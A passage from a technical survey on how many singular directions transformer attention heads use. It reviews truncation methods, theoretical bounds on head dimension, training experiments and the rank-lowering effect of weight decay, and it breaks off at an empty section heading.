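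Sanyal and colleagues' bound on the error doesn't grow with distance. However, it assumes that the truncated queries and keys stay in the original coordinates, which their replacement formula doesn't ensure. If they ran the procedure as written, the increase from 5.47 to 5.58 reflects both truncation and the change of coordinates. Projecting the residual vectors onto the chosen directions and then applying the original weights would keep the original coordinates.

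Some tasks are also too easy to reveal much damage. DistilBERT's accuracy on a five-way sentiment task falls only from 49.95 to 38.2 percent with $\epsilon = 1$ in all six layers, which leaves each head with at most one query-key direction. The model can apparently judge sentiment fairly well with almost no control over where its heads attend, so a small loss on this task is weak evidence that the removed directions were unused.

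### Truncating the product or each matrix

Many compression methods factor $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately. The Eckart-Young theorem then applies to each matrix, but not to the product that determines the head's behavior. In the rebalanced toy head, $W_K$ has singular values of 2 and 1. Dropping its weaker direction removes half of the squared strength of $W_{QK}$, while dropping the weaker direction of $W_{QK}$ removes a tenth.

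In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced LASER, an influential method that replaces individual weight matrices in selected layers with low-rank versions. They found that this improved accuracy on some tasks, mostly when they truncated MLP matrices in later layers. ASVD and SVD-LLM also treat each matrix separately, but they account for its inputs. According to Sanyal and colleagues, ASVD rescales a matrix's columns by the size of the activations before decomposing it, and SVD-LLM transforms the inputs so that the singular values it drops correspond to the error in the matrix's output.

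Meng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CLOVER*, instead decomposed both products of every head, without using any text to choose the directions. They tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has a head dimension of 64 and no rotary position embeddings. For comparison, they also used a common pruning method, deleting each head's original coordinates with the smallest norms. They removed the same share from every layer. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is 14.78 for the original model. The last column gives the truncated model's perplexity after they retrained its attention layers on 131 million tokens of web text.

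| Kept per head, of 64 | Singular directions dropped | Coordinates dropped | Singular directions dropped, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 15.89 | 33.76 | 15.77 |
| 48 | 17.45 | 78.36 | 16.05 |
| 40 | 20.95 | 159.4 | 16.48 |
| 32 | 35.12 | 338.9 | 17.13 |
| 24 | 85.25 | 538.5 | 18.40 |
| 16 | 187.4 | 708.8 | 20.99 |

Removing a quarter of the singular directions raises perplexity by 18 percent, and removing half of them more than doubles it. Pruning coordinates does much more damage because each coordinate usually mixes strong and weak singular directions, so deleting a few damages the strong ones too.

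When each head keeps only 16 directions, retraining lowers perplexity from 187.4 to 20.99. The trained heads relied on far more than 16 directions, but the model could learn to work with 16 at a perplexity moderately higher than the original model's. The number of directions a trained head uses therefore differs from the number the architecture needs, which researchers measure by training models with smaller heads from the start.

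*A3* combines the two ideas, factoring the products and using text to choose what to keep. For the query-key product it uses the formula above. For the output-value product it minimizes the error in the head's output, so only the input side needs stretching. The relevant input is the average of the residual vectors under the head's attention weights, $p_i = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$. If $C_p$ is the average of $p_i p_i^\top$ over the sample, the best rank-$r$ approximation is

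$$\widetilde W_{OV} = \big[\,W_{OV}\, C_p^{1/2}\,\big]_r\, C_p^{-1/2}.$$

This is optimal for each head by itself, but not necessarily for the layer. Wong and colleagues justify treating heads separately by claiming that the squared error of the layer's output is at most the sum of the heads' squared errors. This bound fails when the errors reinforce each other. For example, two heads with the same error vector $e$ produce a total squared error of $4\|e\|^2$, twice the sum of their separate squared errors.

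The *A3* experiments on MPT-7B, which doesn't rotate its queries and keys, come closest to separating the effect of using text from the effect of factoring the product. They compare *A3* with CLOVER and with Palu, which uses text but factors the key and value matrices separately. All three methods reduce the parameters and the stored keys and values by the same amount. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

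| Method | What it factors | Uses text | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | Products | No | 77.78 | 795 | 7,895 | 14,434 |
| Palu | Separate matrices | Yes | 8.73 | 10.60 | 25.09 | 13,714 |
| A3 | Products | Yes | 8.05 | 9.19 | 15.58 | 849 |

For this model, using text matters far more than factoring the products, though factoring still helps, especially once more than half of the directions are gone. On the query-key product, CLOVER is the same as *A3* with $C$ replaced by the identity matrix, so the difference between them directly measures what the Eckart-Young theorem leaves out. That difference seems to vary a lot between models. CLOVER's perplexity at 20 percent is almost ten times that of *A3* on MPT-7B but only about twice as high on the larger MPT-30B (13.07 against 6.73). Wong and colleagues ran all three methods themselves,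 so their implementation could also have affected the results for the other two.

The comparison with SVD-LLM is less informative about heads because it includes the MLP weights and the two methods remove different numbers of directions. When 10 percent of the weights of Llama-2-7B are removed, its perplexity rises from 5.48 to 5.96 with *A3* and to 8.78 with SVD-LLM. SVD-LLM replaces a $d$ by $d$ matrix with two factors that together hold $2dr$ numbers. To save 10 percent, it has to reduce $r$ to $0.45d$, which discards more than half of the matrix's directions. *A3* shrinks the head dimension that the two factors of each query-key or output-value product already share, so it saves 10 percent by dropping 10 percent of the directions.

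Llama-2-7B also uses rotary position embeddings, so *A3* can't truncate its query-key products in the usual way. Instead, *A3* deletes whole pairs of coordinates along with their rotation frequencies. Wong and colleagues call this compromise the method's main limitation. Meng and colleagues consider cross-matrix truncation infeasible for the query-key products of models with rotary embeddings, for the same reason that the *SVD-Attention* results for Llama-2-7B are hard to interpret.

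*MoDeGPT* (2024) also factors pairs of matrices together, using three kinds of decomposition for different parts of the model. It removes 25 to 30 percent of the weights from Llama 2, Llama 3 and OPT models while retaining 90 to 95 percent of their zero-shot performance. The removed weights include MLP weights, so this result doesn't show how much of the performance drop came from compressing either attention product.

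### Whether output-value products need more directions

Several results suggest that output-value products tolerate truncation less well than query-key products. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that removing an average of 45 of the 64 directions from the query-key products alone did about as much harm as deleting 5 coordinates. The resulting perplexity was presumably below 33.76, the value after deleting 8 coordinates from both products. Removing only 40 directions from both products gives a perplexity of 85.25, so most of that damage seems to come from truncating the output-value products.

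Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model, shows a similar difference. Removing every singular direction below a small fixed strength eliminated 56 percent of the query-key parameters and 37 percent of the output-value parameters. Without retraining, the model transcribed a recording with one error, a repeated "and". This shows that many directions in Whisper are nearly empty, but one recording is a very small test. The percentages also depend on the cutoffs, and singular values of different products aren't on the same scale.

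Bhatnagar, Moradifirouzabadi and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-KV*, compared the key and value matrices of Llama-2-7B. They divided each matrix's singular values by its largest one and found that the values usually fall more slowly for $W_V$ than for $W_K$, so truncating both to the same rank causes a larger error in $W_V$ relative to its largest singular value. This evidence is indirect because it concerns single factors rather than the query-key and output-value products. Also, one unusually large singular value in $W_K$ would lower all its other relative values without making the corresponding directions any less useful.

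The difference in the formulas from *A3* plausibly arises because text stretches the query-key product on both sides but the output-value product on only one. In the previous section's example, stretching on both sides reduces the 90 percent threshold rank of a flat query-key product to one. An equally flat output-value product, stretched on only one side, would have a threshold rank of six if the attention-averaged vectors have the same proportions as the residual vectors. The softmax also cancels some errors in the logits, while errors in the head's output go straight into the residual stream.

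None of this establishes a general rule. A proper test would remove the same number of directions from each product in the same model, use text to choose them in both cases, and measure the loss separately for each. It would also need several models, since the gap between the two products could depend on position encoding or on how many heads share their keys and values.

### When half the directions are too few

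Qasim and colleagues found much more severe damage. They truncated the key and value projections of SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, both with a head dimension of 64, and measured how often the truncated models generated the same tokens as the originals. At rank 64, all tokens matched. At rank 32, 5 to 15 percent matched, even though the 32 strongest directions held over 95 percent of the squared strength. Qasim and colleagues conclude that the low-rank structure of attention can't be used for lossy compression without degrading the generated text.

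Their experiment doesn't test the spectra they report. The low effective ranks earlier in their analysis are for $W_{QK}$, but they truncated the key and value projections, which changes both of the head's products. They also chose the directions without using any text. In these models, several query heads share each key and value projection, so one truncation affects all of those heads.

Token matching is also a strict measure. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can change everything that follows. Qasim and colleagues also report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 10.9 between the original and truncated models' predictions, roughly what guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would score. If they compared predictions after the two texts had diverged, much of this number would reflect the different contexts. Measuring both models' predictions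 on the same fixed text would avoid the problem.

*STAR-KV* shows that heavy truncation of keys and values can work under other conditions. Bhatnagar and colleagues let each layer learn how many directions to keep, with separate choices for each head's keys, and briefly trained the model on 3,000 text samples. Removing 60 percent of the stored keys and values from Llama-2-7B lowered its average accuracy on six common-sense tasks from 65.05 to 64.34 percent, and removing 75 percent lowered it to 62.73 percent.

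Accuracy fell more on tasks that require exact retrieval. With 60 percent removed, Llama 3.1 8B's average on the RULER benchmark, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, fell from 96.94 to 89.03 percent. On one RULER task, which hides the relevant item among many similar ones, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 86.0 percent. Weak directions may matter most when a head must distinguish tokens that are nearly alike, which common-sense questions rarely require.

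## How much head dimension attention needs: theory and training runs

Truncation can only test heads that are already trained. To learn how large a head dimension the architecture needs, theorists study which functions a head of a given dimension can compute, and experimenters train models with different head dimensions from the start.

### Producing any attention pattern

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved a theorem about how text length affects which attention weights a head can produce when its dimension equals the width $d$ of the residual stream. If a text has $L \le d$ tokens with linearly independent residual vectors, then for any table $A$ of positive attention weights whose rows sum to one, some choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produces exactly those weights. If $L > d$, there are residual vectors and attention weights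 for which no choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ works.

The first part has a short proof. Let the rows of $X$ be the residual vectors. Because they are independent, there is a matrix $X^+$ with $XX^+ = I$, and the head can use

$$W_{QK} = \sqrt{d_h}\; X^+ (\log A)\,(X^+)^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Z = \frac{X W_{QK} X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \log A,$$

where the logarithm applies to each entry. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which gives back $A$, and dividing by the row sums changes nothing because they are already one.

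For the second part, Bhojanapalli and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional residual stream and two tokens, whose residual vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero, so it can only split its attention evenly. This limit comes from the narrow stream. Real models have a wide stream and a small head dimension, and for them the construction gives a slightly different threshold. The $W_{QK}$ above has the same rank as $\log A$. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change its softmax, so a rank of $L-1$ is always enough. Most tables $A$ need a rank that high, so a head can produce every pattern only if $d_h \ge L - 1$.

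By this standard, a head dimension of 128 is far too small for a text of thousands of tokens. Preventing tokens from attending to later ones lowers the required dimension only to about $L/2$. But the weights in the theorem are chosen to fit a particular text, whereas a trained head uses one $W_{QK}$ for all texts and needs only the patterns that help with its task. The theorem therefore doesn't show that narrow heads perform badly in practice.

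### Training BERT with different head dimensions

Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommend setting the head dimension to the sequence length, regardless of the number of heads. They tested this on 24-layer versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens. The table gives F1 on the SQuAD question-answering dataset and accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

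| Width | Heads | Head dimension | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 336M | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 336M | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 336M | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 32 | 130M | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 142M | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 128 | 168M | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 256 | 218M | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 16 | 128 | 218M | 90.43 | 83.9 |
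| 512 | 32 | 128 | 319M | 90.95 | 84.9 |

The three models of width 1,024 have the same number of parameters. Cutting their head dimension from 128 to 32, while quadrupling the number of heads, lowers scores by only 0.44 points on SQuAD and 0.6 on MNLI.

In the narrower models with eight heads, performance rises with head dimension, but so does the number of parameters. Two other models have different head dimensions but the same number of parameters, 218 million. One has eight heads of dimension 256, the other has sixteen of dimension 128, and their scores are almost identical. Raising head dimension from 128 to 256 therefore helped about as much as adding the same number of weights as extra heads.

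The results don't show a clear threshold at the sequence length either. Raising the head dimension from 64 to 128 added 0.09 points on SQuAD, while raising it from 128 to 256 added 0.73. In a separate language-modeling experiment with texts of up to 256 tokens, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a head dimension of 32. With enough heads, these models of width 256 outperformed standard models of width 512. That supports choosing the head dimension and the number of heads separately, but the head dimension evidently didn't need to equal the sequence length.

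### A function that needs full rank

Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, asked a harder question: can many narrow heads replace one wide head when the weights have to work for every input? Their target is the nearest-neighbor function. Its inputs are $N$ points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a query point $y$, all of length one in $d$ dimensions, and its output is the point closest to $y$. Because

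$$\|x_i - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i^\top y,$$

the closest point is the one with the largest dot product. A single head with $d_h = d$ can find it for any $N$ by using $W_{QK} = cI$ and $W_{OV} = I$. If $c$ is large enough, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the closest point.

Heads of a smaller dimension $r$ do much worse, even with only two points to choose from. Amsel and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at least $\epsilon$ whenever the number of heads $H$ satisfies

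$$H \le C \cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)},$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is at most a constant divided by $d+1$ and $r \le d - 3$. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, $d = 768$ and $r = 64$, the power of two is about $2^{470}$, although the constant $C$ is unspecified. If the layer can tolerate a larger error, the required number of heads grows roughly as $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$.

The proof uses the symmetry of the target, which treats every direction equally. Amsel and colleagues expand the target in spherical harmonics, which extend the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis to a sphere. A head of dimension $r$ depends on only $r$ directions of the attended points, which limits how many harmonics of each degree it can contribute to. For $d = 64$ and $r = 8$, there are 45,696 harmonics of degree 3, and one head can cover at most 165 of them, so covering them all takes at least 277 heads. Degree 5 takes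 at least 8,064 heads. Enough of the target's strength is in the higher degrees that omitting them causes a substantial error.

This bound holds even with a full-rank $W_{OV}$ and for any method of computing attention weights from $y$ and an $r$-dimensional projection of the points, including rotary position embeddings. But the exponential bound is uninformative when $r$ is half of $d$ or more, because the exponent is then negative. A second theorem covers a combination of nearest-neighbor functions with biases. It shows that even a constant error requires a number of heads exponential in $d - r$, unless the heads have extremely large output weights.

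The main assumption behind these bounds is that the points are spread evenly over the sphere. If the points all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, a head of dimension $k$ finds the nearest neighbor exactly by projecting onto it. Residual vectors from real text strongly favor some directions, so the bounds don't transfer directly to language models.

### What additional layers change

With a second attention layer, even heads of dimension 1 can approximate the nearest-neighbor function for two points. The 2024 preprint *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* gives a construction based on voting. A random head of dimension 1 picks the correct point slightly more than half the time, with an advantage of order $1/\sqrt d$, so with enough heads the majority is almost always right. The construction attaches a label to each point so that the second layer can count the votes and retrieve the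 winner. It needs on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads, far fewer than exponentially many but still a lot compared with one full-rank head.

Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size works for every number of points, however many layers it has. Neither they nor anyone they cite has proved this. In their slides, they say they don't know whether a low-rank transformer is weaker.

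Their experiments give the conjecture some support. They trained transformers to find, for each of 16 points in 64 dimensions, the point farthest from it. They used the farthest point because the nearest would be the point itself. With one layer, only full-rank heads, of dimension 64, worked. Even 128 heads of dimension 32 failed, despite having 64 times as many attention weights as a single full-rank head. Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. In two-layer models, the low-rank versions became less accurate as the number of points grew, while the full-rank version stayed accurate.

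The same pattern appears in a widely studied regression task. The prompt contains vectors $x_i$ with their values $w^\top x_i$, and the model has to predict the value for a new vector without being given $w$. Amsel and colleagues found that fewer, wider heads improved accuracy at the same number of parameters. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with eight heads on the task. The models failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the vectors.

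Kuang and colleagues also raised the rank without the usual increase in weights, by replacing $W_{QK}$ with matrices built from many small blocks and fixed rearrangements of coordinates. At width 256, such a matrix can have rank 256 with as many weights as an ordinary query-key product of rank 16. On the regression task, these models outperformed standard attention at every computing budget, which makes low rank a more likely cause of the earlier failures than too few weights. Their gains on language modeling came from a different design, which compares nearby tokens more flexibly than distant ones.

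Other tasks benefit from more heads. Tesfaye and colleagues (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, found that training reliably produced two-head solutions to a problem on graphs with cycles, while one-head models had difficulty reaching the best solution. For a fixed number of weights, the best head dimension depends on whether the task requires one detailed comparison or several different ones.

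### Theory that favors smaller heads

By contrast, *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) proves that a model can replace $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with lower-dimensional versions, with an error in the attention weights that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$ as the text length $L$ grows. The error shrinks because the softmax becomes less sensitive to errors in the logits, by a factor of order $1/L$, when it spreads its weight over more tokens.

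That condition explains why the result is compatible with the lower bounds. A head that divides its attention evenly between two tokens remains just as sensitive no matter how many other tokens the text contains, and finding a nearest neighbor requires this kind of close decision. The theory therefore supports small dimensions for heads that average over many tokens, but applies much less to heads that must select one.

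### Sharing keys and values between heads

*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* tests a different kind of restriction. The method, LRKV, gives each layer one shared key matrix and lets each head add a low-rank correction:

$$W_K^{(h)} = W_K^{\text{shared}} + B_h U_h.$$

It treats the value matrices the same way and leaves the queries unrestricted. Only the differences between heads have low rank. The shared matrix can have full rank, so each head's key matrix and its query-key and output-value products can still have rank $d_h$.

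The paper compares LRKV with other designs in models trained on educational web text, with 100 billion tokens for the smallest size and 50 billion for the others. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. LRKV stores 45 to 53 percent as many keys and values as standard attention.

| Parameters | Standard | Multi-query | Multi-head latent | LRKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128M | 2.903 | 2.929 | 2.901 | 2.893 |
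| 1.2B | 2.530 | 2.573 | 2.564 | 2.509 |
| 2.5B | 2.389 | 2.408 | 2.392 | 2.376 |
| 6.3B | 2.319 | 2.304 | 2.377 | 2.288 |

LRKV has the lowest loss at every size, but its advantage over standard attention is only 0.3 to 1.3 percent, and some of that probably doesn't come from low rank. In the 128M model, raising the rank of the corrections from 8 to 128 lowered the loss from 2.908 to 2.877. The reported memory use implies a head dimension of 128, so with corrections of rank 128 each head can have any key and value matrices it could have in standard attention. The loss is still 0.026 lower than with standard attention, so writing the weights as a sum seems to make training more effective.

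Unlike the scores in earlier sections, the paper's "effective rank" also measures how much a layer's heads differ from one another, not how many singular directions any one head uses. It treats each head's $W_{QK}$ as one long vector, compares these vectors across the layer, and applies an entropy measure to the table of similarities. Eighteen rank-1 heads that respond to unrelated directions would score 100 percent, while eighteen identical heads of rank 128 would score about 6 percent. In the 2.5B model, LRKV scores 98.3 percent and standard attention 98.9 percent, so LRKV's heads are nearly as different from one another as those in standard attention.

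### Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, the design in DeepSeek-V3, restricts what the heads of a layer can read together. As McCormick explains in *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*, the layer first reduces each residual vector from 7,168 numbers to a shared vector of 512. All 128 heads compute their keys and values from this shared vector:

$$c = Dx, \qquad k^{(h)} = U_K^{(h)} c, \qquad v^{(h)} = U_V^{(h)} c.$$

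Here $D$ has 512 rows, and each $U$ reduces 512 numbers to the head's 128. The model computes queries from a separate shared vector of 1,536 numbers. These formulas leave out the small additional key that the model uses for rotary positions.

Latent attention still allows each head's products to have rank 128, because the 512-number step is wider than the head, but it limits the heads' combined rank. The stacked key matrices of 128 standard heads could have rank 7,168, the full dimension of a token. With latent attention, their combined rank is at most 512, and the values come from the same 512 numbers. Four heads using entirely separate dimensions would fill that space, so the 128 heads have to overlap heavily.

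McCormick also measured individual output-value products in DeepSeek-V3, counting the directions needed to reach 99.9 percent of the sum of squared singular values. In layer 13, about 16 of the 128 heads need only roughly half their directions, so the rest are close to empty. A random head would need nearly all of them. In a middle layer, the value and output matrices of every head are close to full rank. But a head can need nearly all its directions to reach a threshold this strict even if one direction dominates.

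The evidence on whether latent attention reduces performance is mixed. DeepSeek's developers say that latent attention outperforms standard attention, according to McCormick, but in the comparison above it has a higher loss at three of the four sizes. Details of the design may matter. In work by Reagen and Jha, described in NYU's *Random matrix analysis reveals capacity bottlenecks in transformer multi-head attention*, a variant called MLA-Decoupled kept a normalized rank above 60 percent in all layers, while standard attention collapsed after five layers. The query-key products of GPT-2 small show no such collapse, so this finding may depend on the model or the measure.

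### Narrower queries and keys

Several truncation results suggest that query-key products need fewer directions than output-value products, so designers could give queries and keys a smaller dimension than values. *Loki* (2024) reports that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B, 90 percent of the variance in queries and keys lies in relatively few directions, while values need close to the full head dimension. It suggests that queries and keys can be simpler because they only produce one number per pair of tokens. The measurements are better evidence than this argument, which isn't sufficient by itself because the nearest-neighbor function also needs only one number per pair but requires full rank.

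Two recent methods let the query-key dimension differ from the value dimension. *DimPO* (2026) learns a projection that shrinks queries and keys while preserving each query's ranking of the keys, and leaves values at full width. *RACE* (2026) sets one target dimension for queries and keys and another for values. Both start from trained heads, so their results can't show what a model would learn if its queries and keys were narrow from the start of training.

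A direct test would be to train models with different query-key dimensions while keeping the output-value dimension fixed. The BERT experiments changed both dimensions together, so their gains could have come from either product.

### Why a trained head may leave dimensions unused

Training can use the full head dimension when a task requires it. In the one-layer models that Amsel and colleagues trained on the farthest-point task, the query-key products came very close to $-cI$, with $c$ above 1,000. All 64 singular values of $-cI$ are equal, so its effective rank is the highest possible by every measure.

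The heads in a language model have different functions, but designers normally give them all the same dimension. The heads that need the most dimensions can therefore be a reason to make every head larger than most of them need to be. If 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads needed all 64 dimensions and the rest needed only 8, reducing every head to 8 could damage the model even though the median head would lose nothing.

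## How weight decay and the optimizer change the rank

A head's final rank also depends on the training method. Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. GPT-3, Llama 2 and the original Vision Transformer were all trained with a decay strength of 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that when a model multiplies two matrices, decay on both favors a product of low rank.

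### Why decay on two factors favors a low-rank product

Write the product as $AB^\top$. For $W_{QK}$, $A = W_Q^\top$ and $B = W_K^\top$, and for $W_{OV}$, $A = W_O$ and $B = W_V^\top$. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training loss $L$:

$$L(AB^\top) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big),$$

where $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The loss depends only on the product, but the penalty also depends on how the two factors divide the product's strength between them. The lowest possible penalty for a given product is $\lambda$ times its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, $\|W\|_* = \sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots$

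To see this, let $U$ and $V$ hold the singular vectors of $AB^\top$. Then

$$\|AB^\top\|_* = \text{Tr}(U^\top A B^\top V) \;\le\; \|A\|\,\|B\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the second holds because $(\|A\| - \|B\|)^2$ can't be negative. The bound is tight exactly when $A^\top A = B^\top B$. For a query-key product, this condition is $W_Q W_Q^\top = W_K W_K^\top$, which means the two factors have matching sizes and overlaps along the head's internal coordinates.

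In the toy head from the first section, $\|W_Q\|^2 = 50$ and $\|W_K\|^2 = 2$, so half their sum is 26. Dividing $W_Q$ by $\sqrt5$ and multiplying $W_K$ by $\sqrt5$ lowers this to 10 without changing $W_{QK}$. Fully balanced factors lower it to the nuclear norm of $W_{QK}$, $6.71 + 2.24 \approx 8.94$. Decay can lower it further only by shrinking the singular values of $W_{QK}$.

The nuclear norm favors low rank because it pushes equally hard on strong and weak directions. Reducing any singular value by 0.01 lowers the penalty by $0.01\lambda$, so a direction disappears if it lowers the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2$ on the product itself would push more weakly as $\sigma$ approached zero, and would leave weak directions in place.

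Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this pressure starts well before training converges. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the loss gradients cancel out of the equation for the imbalance between the factors, and only the decay remains:

$$A^\top A - B^\top B = e^{-2\lambda t}\,Q,$$

where $Q$ is the initial imbalance and the units of $t$ absorb the learning rate. As long as the weights stay bounded, the penalty therefore approaches the nuclear norm exponentially fast. They also proved that the penalized loss has the same local minima as a loss with an explicit nuclear-norm penalty, among products whose rank the head dimension allows.

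### A linear example

The effect on rank is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network. Kobayashi and colleagues fitted the product of two 5 by 5 matrices to a diagonal target with entries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the error is $\frac12\|AB^\top - D\|^2$, each singular value of the solution minimizes

$$\tfrac12(\sigma - s)^2 + \lambda\sigma, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma = \max(s - \lambda,\, 0),$$

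where $s$ is the target value. For comparison, the table includes a single matrix trained with ordinary decay, whose singular values are $s/(1+\lambda)$. Both use $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 5 |

With two factors, the rank falls from 5 to 3 and the participation ratio from 3.1 to 2.0. With a single matrix, decay scales all directions equally, so neither number changes. The plot's caption omits the factor of one half in front of the error. Without that factor, each singular value would fall by $\lambda/2$ instead of $\lambda$.

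### The spectrum of a trained softmax head

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, derived a similar formula for a head with a softmax. Their head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so its query-key product is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It learns from noisy examples that a target head with a known product $S_0$ generates from random Gaussian tokens. When the width is large and the number of examples is proportional to its square, the learned product has the same spectrum as

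$$\eta\,\big[\,S_0 + \delta Z - \epsilon I\,\big]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative eigenvalues to zero and $Z$ is a random symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between $-2$ and 2. The number $\delta$ measures the noise from limited data, $\epsilon$ reflects the weight decay, and $\eta$ is an overall scale.

Suppose $\delta = 0.5$ and the target has a few eigenvalues of 2, with the rest zero. The noise then spreads the zero eigenvalues over the range from $-1$ to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, about 20 percent of the noise directions survive. With $\epsilon = 1$, none do, while the target's own directions remain at about $1.1\eta$. In this model, decay removes directions that mostly fit noise. With $\epsilon = 0$, half of the noise directions would still vanish, but only because this head can't have negative eigenvalues, a restriction that doesn't apply to heads with separate queries and keys.

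The theory also predicts that training can produce a lower rank than the architecture allows. Once the head dimension is large enough to hold the surviving directions, increasing it further doesn't change the training or test error. More data has the opposite effect to weight decay. If the target's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, its directions emerge from the noise one after another as the number of examples grows, so the learned product gains useful directions.

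Boncoraglio and colleagues found that learning two factors also works better than learning the product directly when the target's rank $p_0$ is far below the width $d$. The factored version needs on the order of $d\,p_0$ examples, compared with $d^2$ for direct training. They only sketch a proof, but simulations with the Adam optimizer at widths of 100 to 200 closely matched the predictions. This setting probably differs most from a language model in its data, since the residual vectors of real text are far from independent Gaussian vectors and the main simulations used sequences of two tokens.

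*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak directions. It places a Gaussian prior on the query and key factors, the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay, and averages over all factor pairs with a given product instead of choosing the pair with the smallest penalty. The resulting penalty resembles the nuclear norm for large singular values but a squared penalty for small ones, so it doesn't push the small ones all the way to zero. If noisy training behaves more like this average than like exact minimization, weak directions could survive where the nuclear-norm argument predicts they would vanish. The paper also cites a proof that gradient flow on one-layer softmax attention with separate keys and queries implicitly favors a low nuclear norm, so turning off weight decay may not entirely remove the preference for low rank.

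### Training runs that vary the decay

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients and applies the decay separately, so the exponential result above doesn't hold exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if AdamW converges to small weights, it converges to a stationary point of the loss plus an ordinary squared penalty. The strength of that penalty is $\lambda$ times the constant that prevents division by zero. This constant was $10^{-8}$ in their language-model runs, so the penalty would be negligible.

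In practice, training never comes to rest, because the gradient fluctuates from batch to batch. If $s$ is the typical size of a weight's gradient, AdamW's updates balance the decay on average when the mean gradient equals $-\lambda s$ times the weight. This corresponds to a squared penalty of strength $\lambda s$, which is usually far larger than the penalty at rest. The nuclear-norm argument still applies when $s$ is about the same for all the weights in a factor. If $s$ varies, the argument is only approximate, so we need experiments to tell whether the rank falls.

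Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay on the attention weights while keeping it fixed elsewhere. In their smallest test, associative recall, a two-layer transformer without MLPs receives 20 pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and has to output the second token of that pair. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the output-value product in the first layer and balanced its factors sooner. It had the same effects on the query-key product.

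They then trained 125-million-parameter language models, with 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer, on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They also trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet photographs. In both, the average 95 percent pseudo rank of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ fell as weight decay increased, and the usual strength of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. The paper plots these ranks but doesn't give the numbers. The language model plots average over the heads within each layer, so they don't show whether decay lowers the rank of all heads equally or brings a few close to zero.

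The effect on predictions was small. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from the Pile for nine of the 25 decay combinations tested.

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

With a feed-forward decay of 0.1, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowers perplexity by 0.05. The standard errors of the two values are 0.02 and 0.03. An attention decay of 0.1 gives the lowest perplexity at all five feed-forward settings, which is more convincing than any single difference. The results support only a mild version of Kobayashi and colleagues' claim that too much rank reduction seems harmful, because even the strongest attention decay gives lower perplexity than none when the feed-forward decay is 0.1 or 0.25. Decay also changes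 the size of the weights and the effective learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether rank causes either the gain or the loss.

### What the Llama 2 weights show

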